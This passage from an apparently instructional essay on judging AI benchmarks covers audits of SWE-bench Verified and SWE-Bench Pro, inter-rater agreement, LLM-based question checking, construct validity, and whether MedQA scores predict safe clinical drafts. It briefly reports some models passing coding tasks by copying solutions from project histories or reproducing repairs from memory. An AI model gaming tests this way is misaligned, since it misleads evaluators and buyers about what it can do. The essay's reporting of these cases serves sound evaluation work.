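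Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's authors, rejects the general argument that public answers make such a benchmark invalid. In a social media post from June 2026, which did not address the audit by name, Press (2026) pointed out that models scored close to zero at first, so they can't have memorised the answers. This is a good argument about the first models, but it is weaker for later ones, which can memorise more and which OpenAI found reproducing repairs from memory. The research group Epoch AI still runs 484 of the 500 tasks but labels the benchmark "Flawed" (Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*).

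### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. OpenAI had run its contamination check on Pro and found fewer and milder cases than in Verified, but it did not mention a comparable review of Pro's tests when recommending the benchmark.

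The next day a user of the forum LessWrong published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 random Pro tasks. The most common fault was overly lenient tests. One task asks the model to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address. In another, the project's developers had made "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of", and the tests required the same mistake. The audit relied on the language model Claude for much of the analysis, and some of its judgments may be wrong. But the sample was random, so it included tasks that models pass, where lenient tests are easiest to find.

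OpenAI audited Pro and published the results in July as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. Two separate reviews followed. In one, software agents investigated each flagged task several times and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 tasks broken. In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken.

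| Benchmark and date | Tasks reviewed | Reviewers per task | Judged faulty | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, August 2024 | 1,699 at random | 3 developers | 68.3% | About 68% |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | 6 or more engineers | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 | 286 that a filter flagged | Agents and a researcher | 200 | At least 27.4% |
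| SWE-Bench Pro, July 2026 | The same 286 | 5 engineers | 249 | At least 34.1% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% for the whole public benchmark, so the comparable figure is Verified's 16.4%, not the 59.4%.

The engineers reviewed none of the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If they had checked 60 of these at random and found nothing wrong, the upper limit on the share of broken tasks in that group would have been about 5%, or 22 tasks, and the overall share would have been very unlikely to exceed 37%. Mixing some unflagged tasks in with the flagged ones would also have shown how readily the engineers called an ordinary task broken.

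Models can also pass broken tasks. By July the best model passed 80.3% of the public tasks, or 587. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so that model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests, which a model can pass with incomplete work, were the most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. The model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests required. Some models may have looked up the solutions. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

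OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). OpenAI sells models and so has some interest in blaming the test for their failures, but the LessWrong audit had also found serious problems. A reader who commented on the audit had checked the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The reader had reported this to the benchmark's public repository and said that nobody replied. Scale maintains that the text its staff added to each Pro task ensures that models can solve it (Scale Labs).

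### What the released documents could have revealed

Anyone who opened the public files could have found many of the strict tests. A simple program could list the names that the tests require and check whether each one appears in the description, which would have caught `get_annotation`. Tracing a task to its source would have shown that the repair fixed three problems, because the developers listed all three when they submitted it. The project with the reversed "is not one of" later corrected the mistake, and its history records the correction.

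The original tests for Pro's tasks expected particular names and behaviour, so Scale's staff wrote a list of requirements for each task, based partly on the tests. When Deng and colleagues ran two models without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. About two thirds of the successes therefore depended on the additions. The tests may accept only a narrow range of solutions, which would make a task unfair whenever the staff overlooked something its tests require. Deng and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's limitations section that a correct solution may fail the tests.

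The lenient tests were harder to foresee. Deng and colleagues report that people checked every test and dropped those that were irrelevant to the task or too broad. Dropping tests makes unfair failures less likely, but it can also leave part of the task untested. The paper doesn't describe checking for such gaps, or state how many people reviewed each task and how often they agreed. These omissions could have made a reader suspicious, but they couldn't have shown that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

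The two benchmarks' documents did not clearly show which had more faults. Both described their tasks as checked by people. Verified's documents were much more detailed, and its known fault rate is lower, but OpenAI examined a smaller part of it. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) calls for publishing audit results with every ranking.

### When reviewers disagree

Counting faults assumes reviewers can agree on what a fault is. The simplest measure of agreement is how often two people give the same label, but this can look high when one label is very common. Suppose two doctors each call 10 of 100 questions faulty, and only two questions are on both lists. They agree on 84 questions overall, but disagree on 16 of the 18 that at least one of them called faulty.

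Cohen's kappa, or κ, allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each doctor had called a random 10% of the questions faulty, they would have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. They actually agreed on 84%, so their kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

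A dataset can be well documented even when people agree very little on its labels. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) examines data that developers use to make models safer in Hausa, Swahili and French. The study mainly covers training data rather than benchmarks like MedQA, but the labels in such data serve the same purpose as a benchmark's reference answers. It treats each language in a dataset separately and compares what the datasets' papers described with what the makers released. Only six of the 25 language sections had a figure for how well people agreed on the labels in that language.

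Kappa was lowest, at 0.13, for the Kenyan part of XTREMESPEECH, a collection of hostile passages that local fact-checkers each labelled as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues call the collection's documentation otherwise exemplary, and it includes a full statement about the data. If the three labels had been equally common, a kappa of 0.13 would mean that the fact-checkers agreed on about 42% of the passages, compared with 33% by chance.

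The original paper included the Kenyan figure, but readers had to find it and decide what it meant. In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis and colleagues (2022) report that kappa for the whole collection was also low, at 0.23. They explain that some labels were much more common than others, which tends to lower kappa. They also collected only extreme passages, so the fact-checkers had to judge degrees of severity instead of separating hostile speech from ordinary speech. When the same fact-checkers identified whom a passage attacked, kappa was 0.69.

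Onuoha and colleagues suspect the categories are at fault, since trained local people could not tell them apart. That seems likely given the better result for targets, though naming a target may also simply be easier than grading an insult. Whatever the cause, a model that disagrees with one of these labels hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

The same study gives other examples of faults that appear only when someone inspects one part of a dataset. One resource had a minimum translation score of 70, but its makers released Hausa policy documents that scored 66.37 alongside Swahili ones that scored 93.30. Another paper describes 986 Hausa items, but the public release contains only 300. The study's judgments also have limits, because only one person rated each language section, and Onuoha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement between raters.

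For MedQA, this is a reason to report fault rates separately for different kinds of question. The overall rate could be low even if the rate is high among treatment questions, which go out of date faster than anatomy questions and matter more to the hospital's patients.

### Letting language models do the checking

A language model can read all 1,273 questions in an afternoon, while two doctors would struggle to check that many. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses language models to look for three faults in multiple-choice questions. The first is that the question appears on the web. The second is a shortcut, which lets a model pick the right option without seeing the question. To separate lucky guesses from good inferences, the tool also asks the model to work out what the question was, and counts a shortcut only if the model picks the right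 option but infers the wrong question. The third is bad writing, judged by 19 rules that educators use, such as having exactly one correct answer.

The tool was tested against 8,042 human judgments. The table shows the general-purpose language model or combination with the highest kappa on each task, and the accuracy of a judge that gives every question the same verdict.

| What the model looked for | Accuracy | Kappa | Accuracy of always giving one verdict |
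|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies on the web | 71% | 0.44 | 54% |
| Shortcuts | 82% | 0.61 | 64% |
| Writing errors in AI benchmarks | 82% | 0.53 | 74% |
| Writing errors in students' exams | 86% | 0.33 | 93% |

The last row shows why accuracy alone can mislead. Only about 7% of the judgments on students' exams recorded an error, so a judge that never reported any would be right about 93% of the time but useless. The language model was right less often, but it found some of the errors, which raised its kappa. MedQA's questions are also written for students, so this row is probably the most relevant to the hospital. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

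Balepur and colleagues then ran the tool on up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. It reported that 47% of TruthfulQA's questions were on the web, and that every question in HellaSwag, a test of common sense, broke at least two writing rules. Benchmarks based on students' exams had fewer writing errors, but more of their questions, like MedQA's, were online.

Ten models averaged 75% on questions with at least two writing errors and 83% on the rest. Removing the badly written questions moved some models by up to two places in the ranking, more than removing the same number at random did. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, rose from third to first. The hospital is choosing between three models, so a change of that size could decide which one it buys. But the removals were based on the tool's verdicts, most of which people had not confirmed.

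OpenAI's July audit allows a similar comparison on programming tasks. The agents and engineers chose overlapping fault categories in 74% of the cases the agents flagged. The engineers chose lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Some of this difference may arise because an agent can find evidence of a strict test in a failed attempt, whereas a lenient test leaves no failure to investigate. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation itself.

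A model is therefore most useful for deciding which questions people should check. Suppose, *using invented rates*, that 10% of MedQA's 1,273 questions are faulty, and that a model catches 80% of those but also flags 15% of the sound ones. It would flag about 274 questions, of which only 102 would be faulty. The doctors would have to read 274 questions instead of 1,273, and could dismiss the 172 false alarms. The model would miss about 25 faulty questions among the 999 it passed, so the doctors should check a random sample of those as well. They also need to judge the medicine themselves, because BenchMarker's rules are mostly about how a question is written, and a clear, grammatical question can still have the wrong reference answer.

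Repairing the faults can create new ones. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by language models to an existing benchmark to make it harder. BenchMarker estimates that the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one question about how much an element's atomic number changes, the reference answer is "zero" and a supposedly wrong option is "does not change". When Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to fix the writing errors in TruthfulQA, it introduced a new error in 56% of the questions.

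If the doctors find faults in MedQA, the hospital would do better to leave out the affected questions than to rewrite them. It should apply the same exclusions to all three models and report the scores with and without those questions, because only scores on the full set are comparable with published results.

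## Comparing scores with evidence from outside the benchmark

BBQ, a benchmark that tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, has an item about Maria and John, who often go to the gym together. The question is which of them is strong, and the reference answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. Desai and colleagues point out that either bias or weak reasoning could lead a model to pick John. The item is clear and its reference answer is right, so neither better documentation nor another inspection would show which one led to the wrong answer. Finding out requires comparing BBQ scores with other results for the same models.

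The hospital has the same problem with MedQA. Even if it has dropped every faulty question and found no sign that its candidates trained on the rest, the scores may still reflect something other than the ability to draft safe replies. The table lists the main ways to check this.

| Test | What the evaluator computes | Result that would count against MedQA | Data to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Correlation between MedQA scores and other measures of the same construct | Weak correlation with other tests of replying to patients | Scores for a few dozen models on several benchmarks |
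| Separation | Correlation between MedQA scores and measures of different constructs | MedQA scores follow maths scores as closely as they follow other medical scores | The same scores, plus benchmarks of other abilities |
| How models answer | Change in accuracy when someone rewords a question, deletes facts or asks again | Accuracy falls after harmless changes, or survives the loss of essential facts | Altered questions and access to the models |
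| Item statistics | Each question's difficulty, and how well it separates strong models from weak ones | Most questions are too easy to separate the candidates, or strong models fail questions that weak ones pass | Question-by-question results for many models |
| Prediction | Relationship between MedQA scores and corrections to drafts | The top scorer needs many more safety corrections than a rival | Drafts from each model, checked by clinicians |

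### Agreement and separation

Psychologists call the first two tests convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates the first with two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. Evaluators also need the second test because a strong model tends to do well on everything, so scores on the two sets could agree without measuring anything specifically mathematical.

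In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of whether safety benchmarks measure something separate from general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MedQA, and calculated the single weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. They used this combination, which captured 70.8% of the variation, as each model's capability score. They then correlated the capability scores with the scores on each safety benchmark, adjusting the scales so that a higher safety score always meant a safer model.

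| Benchmark | Intended construct | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, where the passage contains the answer | A comparison for the ambiguous questions | 0.77 |
| BBQ, where it doesn't | Not relying on stereotypes | −0.37 |
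| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make a weapon | −0.88 |

A typical capability benchmark would correlate with the combined score at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708), so ETHICS and TruthfulQA behaved much like ordinary capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. They worried that a developer could train a bigger model and advertise the resulting rise in these scores as progress on safety.

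A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is mislabeled. A model that knows more facts may really repeat fewer misconceptions, in which case TruthfulQA measures something worthwhile but adds little to what a general test would show. A low correlation proves even less, since random scores would also produce one. Ren and colleagues give a similar warning about low correlations.

The scoring rule alone can change the result. Ren and colleagues tested calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, with two common measures on the same questions. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the other measure had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if it is no better calibrated.

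Later studies with more models also found a strong general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Desai and colleagues (2026) found that capability benchmarks with different labels often rank models alike. They also measured the influence of format by dividing benchmarks into multiple-choice tests, written answers that must match a reference exactly, and written answers that another language model grades. Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

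If MedQA scores agree with scores on another multiple-choice medical test, this may be partly because both use that format. A comparison with a test where clinicians grade models' written replies would be more convincing.

Evaluators also have to decide in advance which abilities should correlate. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes using a theory that specifies these relationships, for example that reasoning should be related to working memory but not to social intelligence. Some constructs have parts that needn't correlate, so weak agreement isn't always a fault. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five separate signs of a newborn's health. The quality of a reply to a patient may be similar, since a reply can be safe but confusing.

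Their data collection took about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end AI chips. They released the results, so the maker of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and repeat the comparison with fairly little computing.

### What the questions require

Correlations can show that something is wrong with a benchmark's label, but they don't identify the abilities that its questions require. To identify these abilities, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 scales for rating the questions themselves in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, and they cover abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of applied sciences, and understanding what other people think and feel. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample, its ratings had an average correlation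 of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on.

They compared each benchmark's ratings with what its makers said it measured, and looked for two faults. A benchmark lacks sensitivity if its questions don't cover a range of levels of the intended ability, and it lacks specificity if they also demand other abilities. Many benchmarks had at least one of these faults. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required considerable competence on almost every other scale. Several tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty.

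The ratings can also be used to measure a model's ability on each scale, which is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. Adding hundreds of hard questions to the benchmark would lower its percentage score but should leave this figure about the same.

To test whether the ratings were useful, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each of 15 models to predict which questions the model would get right. Given one question the model had answered correctly and one it hadn't, the program gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On benchmarks the program hadn't seen in training, the figure fell to 75%. This accuracy is useful, but far too low to rely on for any single question.

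The hospital could have a model rate 100 MedQA questions and 100 of its patients' messages on the same scales, with a clinician checking some of the ratings. The most important scales are expressing ideas in words, understanding other people's minds, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. If the messages are mostly rated 3 on these and the exam questions mostly 0 or 1, MedQA can't be a sensitive test of what the hospital needs. This outcome seems likely, because Zhou and colleagues found low demands for expression and for understanding other minds in most of the benchmarks they rated.

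This check is a good early one because it needs no data on patients' outcomes. Even a close match wouldn't be enough to show that the benchmark suits its purpose, because the scales leave out things like whether an answer follows British guidance.

### How models reach their answers

A model may correctly answer a question that requires clinical reasoning without doing that reasoning. The hospital could take the urgent-care question about the man with pain on urination, delete the mention of unprotected sex and the laboratory results, and test the model again. A model that still confidently picks *Chlamydia trachomatis* can't have relied on those facts. It may have memorized the question or chosen the most common of the four causes. If this happened on many questions, MedQA scores would be poor evidence of reasoning, although they could still be evidence of knowledge.

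The hospital should also try changes that shouldn't matter, such as different wording. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) argues that models' sensitivity to such changes can bias estimates of their ability. A score from one fixed wording may be higher or lower than the model would get across the different ways people ask.

Asking a model the same question several times can also show whether its mistakes are consistent. Researchers at Princeton explain in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that two models with equal accuracy can fail in different ways, one on the same tasks every time and the other on different tasks in each run. They tested 14 leading models as agents, running each task five times. Models released between early 2024 and late 2025 became steadily more accurate but only slightly more reliable. This matters to the hospital because clinicians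 can learn to watch for a model that always mishandles questions about pregnancy, but unpredictable mistakes are harder to watch for.

### These questions and others like them

A MedQA score can describe how a model does on the benchmark's 1,273 questions, or estimate how it would do on all the similar questions examiners might have written. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". The percentage can be the same for both, but generalized accuracy is less certain because a different set of questions might have been easier or harder.

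In an invented example, a model always gets the same 85% of the MedQA questions right and the same 5% wrong. It gets each of the other 10% right half the time, so its average accuracy is 90%. If the hospital runs the test once, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.9 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and about ±1.6 points for generalized accuracy. Averaging five runs reduces the first margin to 0.4 points, but the second only to about 1.5, because repeating the test reduces the effect of luck in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from having only 1,273 questions.

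Two models may therefore differ clearly on MedQA even when there is no good evidence that they differ on medical exam questions in general. The hospital is not interested in these particular questions, so it should use the wider margin, though that margin still covers only exam questions and not patients' messages.

Statistical models can also estimate how hard each question is. In the simplest version, which Desai and colleagues used for their own analysis, the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability *θ* and the question's difficulty *b*:

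*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The program estimates both from a table of which models got which questions right, so a question is hard if even strong models tend to miss it.

Keller and colleagues used a related method on the results of 22 leading models. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions proved. Models and people may struggle with different things, or the labels may be wrong for people too. The hospital should therefore not assume from MedQA's labels that questions from the later, more clinical stages of the exam are harder for a model.

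The same summary compares two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One asks questions about small tables of penguins and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. When models answered the same question repeatedly, their results were more consistent on the penguin task than on the logic task, a difference the averages did not show.

Questions can also depend on several abilities at once. BenchMIRT, a tool from the research institute Ai2, tries to separate these abilities using the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Item statistics can also make a test cheaper to run by reducing the number of questions needed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports predicting models' performance from only 1% to 3% of the questions in its analysis of eight safety benchmarks. However, shortening an unsuitable test doesn't make it fit its purpose.

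### From exam scores to patients

The most direct evidence about MedQA comes from Alaa and colleagues, who compared it with hospital records. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten doctors' notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the assessment and plan. They tested seven models on both the questions and the notes. The last column below is calculated from the other figures, on the assumption that the overall accuracy on real cases covers all the matched notes.

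| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases, after a correct MedQA answer | Real cases, after a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | About 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | About 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | About 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | About 40% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | About 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | About 39% |
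| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | About 11% |

Alaa and colleagues conclude that a correct MedQA answer doesn't strongly predict success on similar real cases, because models are little more accurate on cases matched to questions they answered correctly than they are overall. The last column is somewhat more favourable to MedQA. For four of the seven models, accuracy was at least 27 points higher on cases matched to correctly answered questions than on those matched to missed ones. Some of this gap may arise because certain conditions are hard to recognise both in an exam and in a patient's notes.

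But the hospital wants to know which model is better, and judging by the table, MedQA scores are a poor guide to that. The rank correlation between the models' MedQA scores and their accuracy on real cases is about −0.04, which is practically zero. Llama 3 was second from last on MedQA and first on the real cases. GPT-4 did poorly on the real cases partly because it often failed to give an answer, but excluding GPT-4 raises the correlation only to about 0.12.

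With only seven models, the measured correlation could be near zero even if the true relationship were fairly strong in either direction. The matching was also rough, as Alaa and colleagues acknowledge, and the models are far weaker than today's. The study gives a reason not to assume that MedQA rankings carry over, but it is weaker evidence that they don't.

It also tested models working alone, whereas the hospital's clinicians will check every draft. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) studied what happens when people are involved. Paid volunteers answered 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU on mathematics, physics and moral judgement, with help from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The models also answered the same questions alone.

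The usual test, in which the model replies with just a letter, was a poor guide to how accurate people were when they used the model, differing from their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely, as a chatbot would, reduced the difference to 10 points. Question by question, the correlation between the model's own accuracy and people's accuracy with its help was only about 0.45. If the two had been the same, the correlation would have been around 0.9, even with the noise in the data.

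The gap between the models also narrowed when people used them. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points on average when the models answered freely on their own. Its lead was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they first tried the question themselves. Chang and colleagues found that people left out information the models needed, but also noticed some mistakes, which Llama made more often.

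The same might happen at the hospital. If clinicians catch most of the weaker model's errors, a large lead on MedQA could turn into a small difference in what patients receive. The randomised trial of medical advice led by Andrew Bean also found that models did far better alone than people did with them, which suggests that much of a model's performance can be lost when the user has no medical training. None of these studies examined replies that a model drafts and a clinician corrects, so they can't settle the hospital's claim, but they do show that accepting it on MedQA scores alone is too risky.

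### When outcomes are scarce or late

This standard is hard to meet for claims about patients' health. Outcome data are expensive and private, and by the time a hospital has a year of them, the supplier will have replaced the model. The hospital's claim is easier to test because it concerns corrections to drafts. Before buying anything, the hospital can give all three models the same old messages and have clinicians correct the drafts without knowing which model wrote them.

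Suppose the best model needs a safety correction in 4% of its drafts and another in 7%. The hospital would need about 900 drafts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. For three models, that is 2,700 drafts, which would take clinicians about 135 hours to review at three minutes each. Using the same messages for every model would probably reduce the number of drafts somewhat. The review would take substantial time, but much less than a trial that follows patients.

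The hospital could use such a comparison to choose which model to license, but it would be only weak evidence that MedQA is valid. With only three candidates, MedQA would rank them correctly one time in six by chance. To learn whether it predicts corrections in general, the hospital would need results for many more models. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals check public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leave the hospital. If twenty hospitals did this, the next one to buy a model might be able to rely on the benchmarks that had predicted well.

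In the meantime, weaker evidence can support narrower claims. Rating what the questions demand can show that a benchmark leaves something out. Simulated users can show whether a model handles incomplete messages. When Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their real conversations, the correlation between its estimates and people's actual accuracy on new questions rose by more than 20 points. A patient simulator would need similar real conversations for training, and someone would have to check it against real patients before trusting it.

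Small field tests come closer to actual use. GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme that supplements ordinary model tests with deliberate attempts to misuse a system and trials with human users in realistic settings. A two-week trial with a few clinicians could reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as drafts so long that people stop reading them, but it would be too small to show that serious errors are rare.

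### The case for rankings

A benchmark may not need to predict any particular outcome as long as it ranks models correctly. Hardt makes the best-known case for this view. Models' percentage scores change from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but their rankings are surprisingly stable. He therefore considers rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks".

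His main example is ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. Researchers built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset of the same size, full of noisy material from the web. When they trained the important model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Someone who had chosen a design by its ImageNet ranking would also have chosen well for ImageNot, but could not have predicted the design's accuracy there.

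This is good evidence about model designs, but every design in the experiment learned from the same data. The hospital's candidates have learned from different data, and one may have had far more practice on exam questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, note that benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways even when they aim to test similar skills. They propose giving every model the same extra training for a benchmark before testing it, which makes the rankings agree. These rankings reflect the models' potential after training, so they would suit a hospital planning to use its own past replies to train each candidate, but not one that will use a commercial model without further training.

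Rankings are also least reliable between models with close scores, which is where a buyer most often needs them. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the score gaps between neighbours in the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified are smaller than the errors in its tests. The problem is partly that most such benchmarks record only a pass or a fail. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests discard. The hospital could avoid this in its own comparison by recording how serious each correction was, since a missing drug warning matters more than a wrong clinic phone number.

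## Deciding whether to use the benchmark and recording why

Now that the hospital has finished its checks, it can use MedQA for the claim as written, use it for a narrower claim, repair or supplement it, or reject it.

### A rule for deciding

The hospital's claim depends on a series of steps that lead from correct letters on an exam to safe replies to patients. For each step, the hospital should ask whether any check found a failure that breaks it, and whether any check found evidence that it holds. It can then decide as follows:

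1. If every step has evidence behind it and none has failed, use the benchmark for the claim.
2. If a step has failed or has no evidence behind it, look for a narrower claim that doesn't need that step. If the narrower claim would still help with a decision, use the benchmark for that.
3. If the hospital still needs the original claim, find out whether it can mend the step at a reasonable cost, by removing faulty items or adding another test.
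4. If no narrower claim is useful and no repair is affordable, reject the benchmark.

Scoring each check out of ten and taking the average would be misleading, because a high score on one check can't make up for a failure on another. A benchmark that got 9 on six checks and 0 on outside evidence would average 7.7, which looks respectable, but knowing exactly where the exam questions came from doesn't make exam scores any more likely to predict safety corrections.

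One check can make up for the lack of another if both concern the same step. Jin and colleagues don't describe any check of the reference answers, but that matters less once the hospital's doctors have checked a sample themselves. A direct test can make up for more missing information. If other hospitals had shown that MedQA rankings predicted corrections for similar models, this hospital wouldn't need to know who wrote the questions.

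### Which failures are decisive

The same fault can invalidate one claim and hardly affect another, so the hospital should estimate how much the fault could change the result and compare that with how precise the result has to be.

Suppose the doctors find 4 faulty questions in a random sample of 100, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10% for the share of faulty questions in the whole benchmark. If a tenth of the questions are faulty, a model's score could be up to ten points away from the share it really got right. A model that scores 65% would then have got at most 75% right, so these faults don't matter much if the hospital only wants to spot models with large gaps in their knowledge. But they could easily put two models that score 93% and 92% in the wrong order.

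A leak normally raises a score, so it casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. A model that may have seen the questions and still misses a third of them almost certainly lacks some of the knowledge they test. A suspected leak can therefore be enough reason to reject a benchmark for ranking models but still be acceptable if the benchmark is only used to screen out weak ones.

Some faults, such as American spelling or not knowing which of three exam-preparation websites a question came from, need only a sentence in the report. Disclosure doesn't help when the decision depends on the missing evidence. If the hospital licenses the top-scoring model and notes that nobody knows whether MedQA predicts safe replies, it has still chosen a model by a score that may be irrelevant.

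### The hospital's decision

The table lists the checks together. The entries in italics are invented because they depend on work the hospital would have to do itself.

| Check | What the hospital found | What it supports | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | MedQA's makers wrote for researchers, while the hospital wants to choose a product | Treating a score as evidence about medical knowledge | Whether more exam knowledge means safer drafts |
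| Screening | The questions are in English and free to download, but they look nothing like patients' messages | Keeping MedQA for a minor role | Whether the hospital overlooked a better benchmark |
| Documentation | The paper names the sources and the scoring rule, but has no evidence that scores apply to a particular group of patients | Repeating the test | Whether scores mean the same for British outpatients |
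| Provenance | The American questions come from exam-preparation websites, and copies differ in the number of options | Calling a score a result on American practice questions | Who wrote the reference answers, and when |
| Contamination | *Two suppliers searched for MedQA and removed what they found, and the third won't say. All three models did two to four points worse on 100 new questions.* | No sign that one model gained far more than the others | Whether a smaller leak changed the order |
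| Items and scoring | *Doctors found 4 faulty questions in 100, and the scorer handled every trial answer correctly* | A fault rate of about 10% at most | Which of the other 1,173 questions are faulty |
| Outside evidence | Among seven older models, MedQA rankings had almost no relationship with accuracy on real cases | No conclusion about safety corrections | Whether MedQA ranks current models correctly |

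The original claim fails in the last row. The hospital has no evidence that the model with the highest MedQA score will need few safety corrections, and removing faulty questions wouldn't provide any, so it shouldn't use MedQA to choose between the three models.

MedQA can support the narrower claim that a model lacks some of the medical knowledge tested by American practice questions if it scores below 70% on the four-option test questions in the hospital's own run without web search. Even if a tenth of the questions were faulty, correcting them would still leave its score below 80%.

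The hospital should treat a score below 70% as a reason to look more closely, not as automatic grounds for exclusion. Llama 3, for example, did best on real cases in the study by Alaa and colleagues despite a low MedQA score. A low score may also come from a bad set-up. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, and recommends comparing a small trial run with the developer's published scores.

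Suppose the three candidates, all leading models, score 93%, 92% and 90% on MedQA. These scores give the hospital no reason to drop any of them, and the gaps are too small to show much, even about how well the models answer exam questions. The hospital then has to supplement MedQA with the blind comparison of drafts and choose by that. MedQA would be more useful if the hospital were considering a dozen small, cheap models and couldn't have clinicians read drafts from all of them.

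The hospital will probably adjust its instructions to each model before the comparison. NAAIMES advises evaluators to use one set of items for this and report results only on another. Its rule of thumb is 70–80% of the items for adjustment and 20–30% for the final test, though it considers the absolute numbers of items more important than the percentages. Since the hospital needs about 900 messages for the final comparison, it should set those aside first and adjust the instructions using other messages.

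### What to write down

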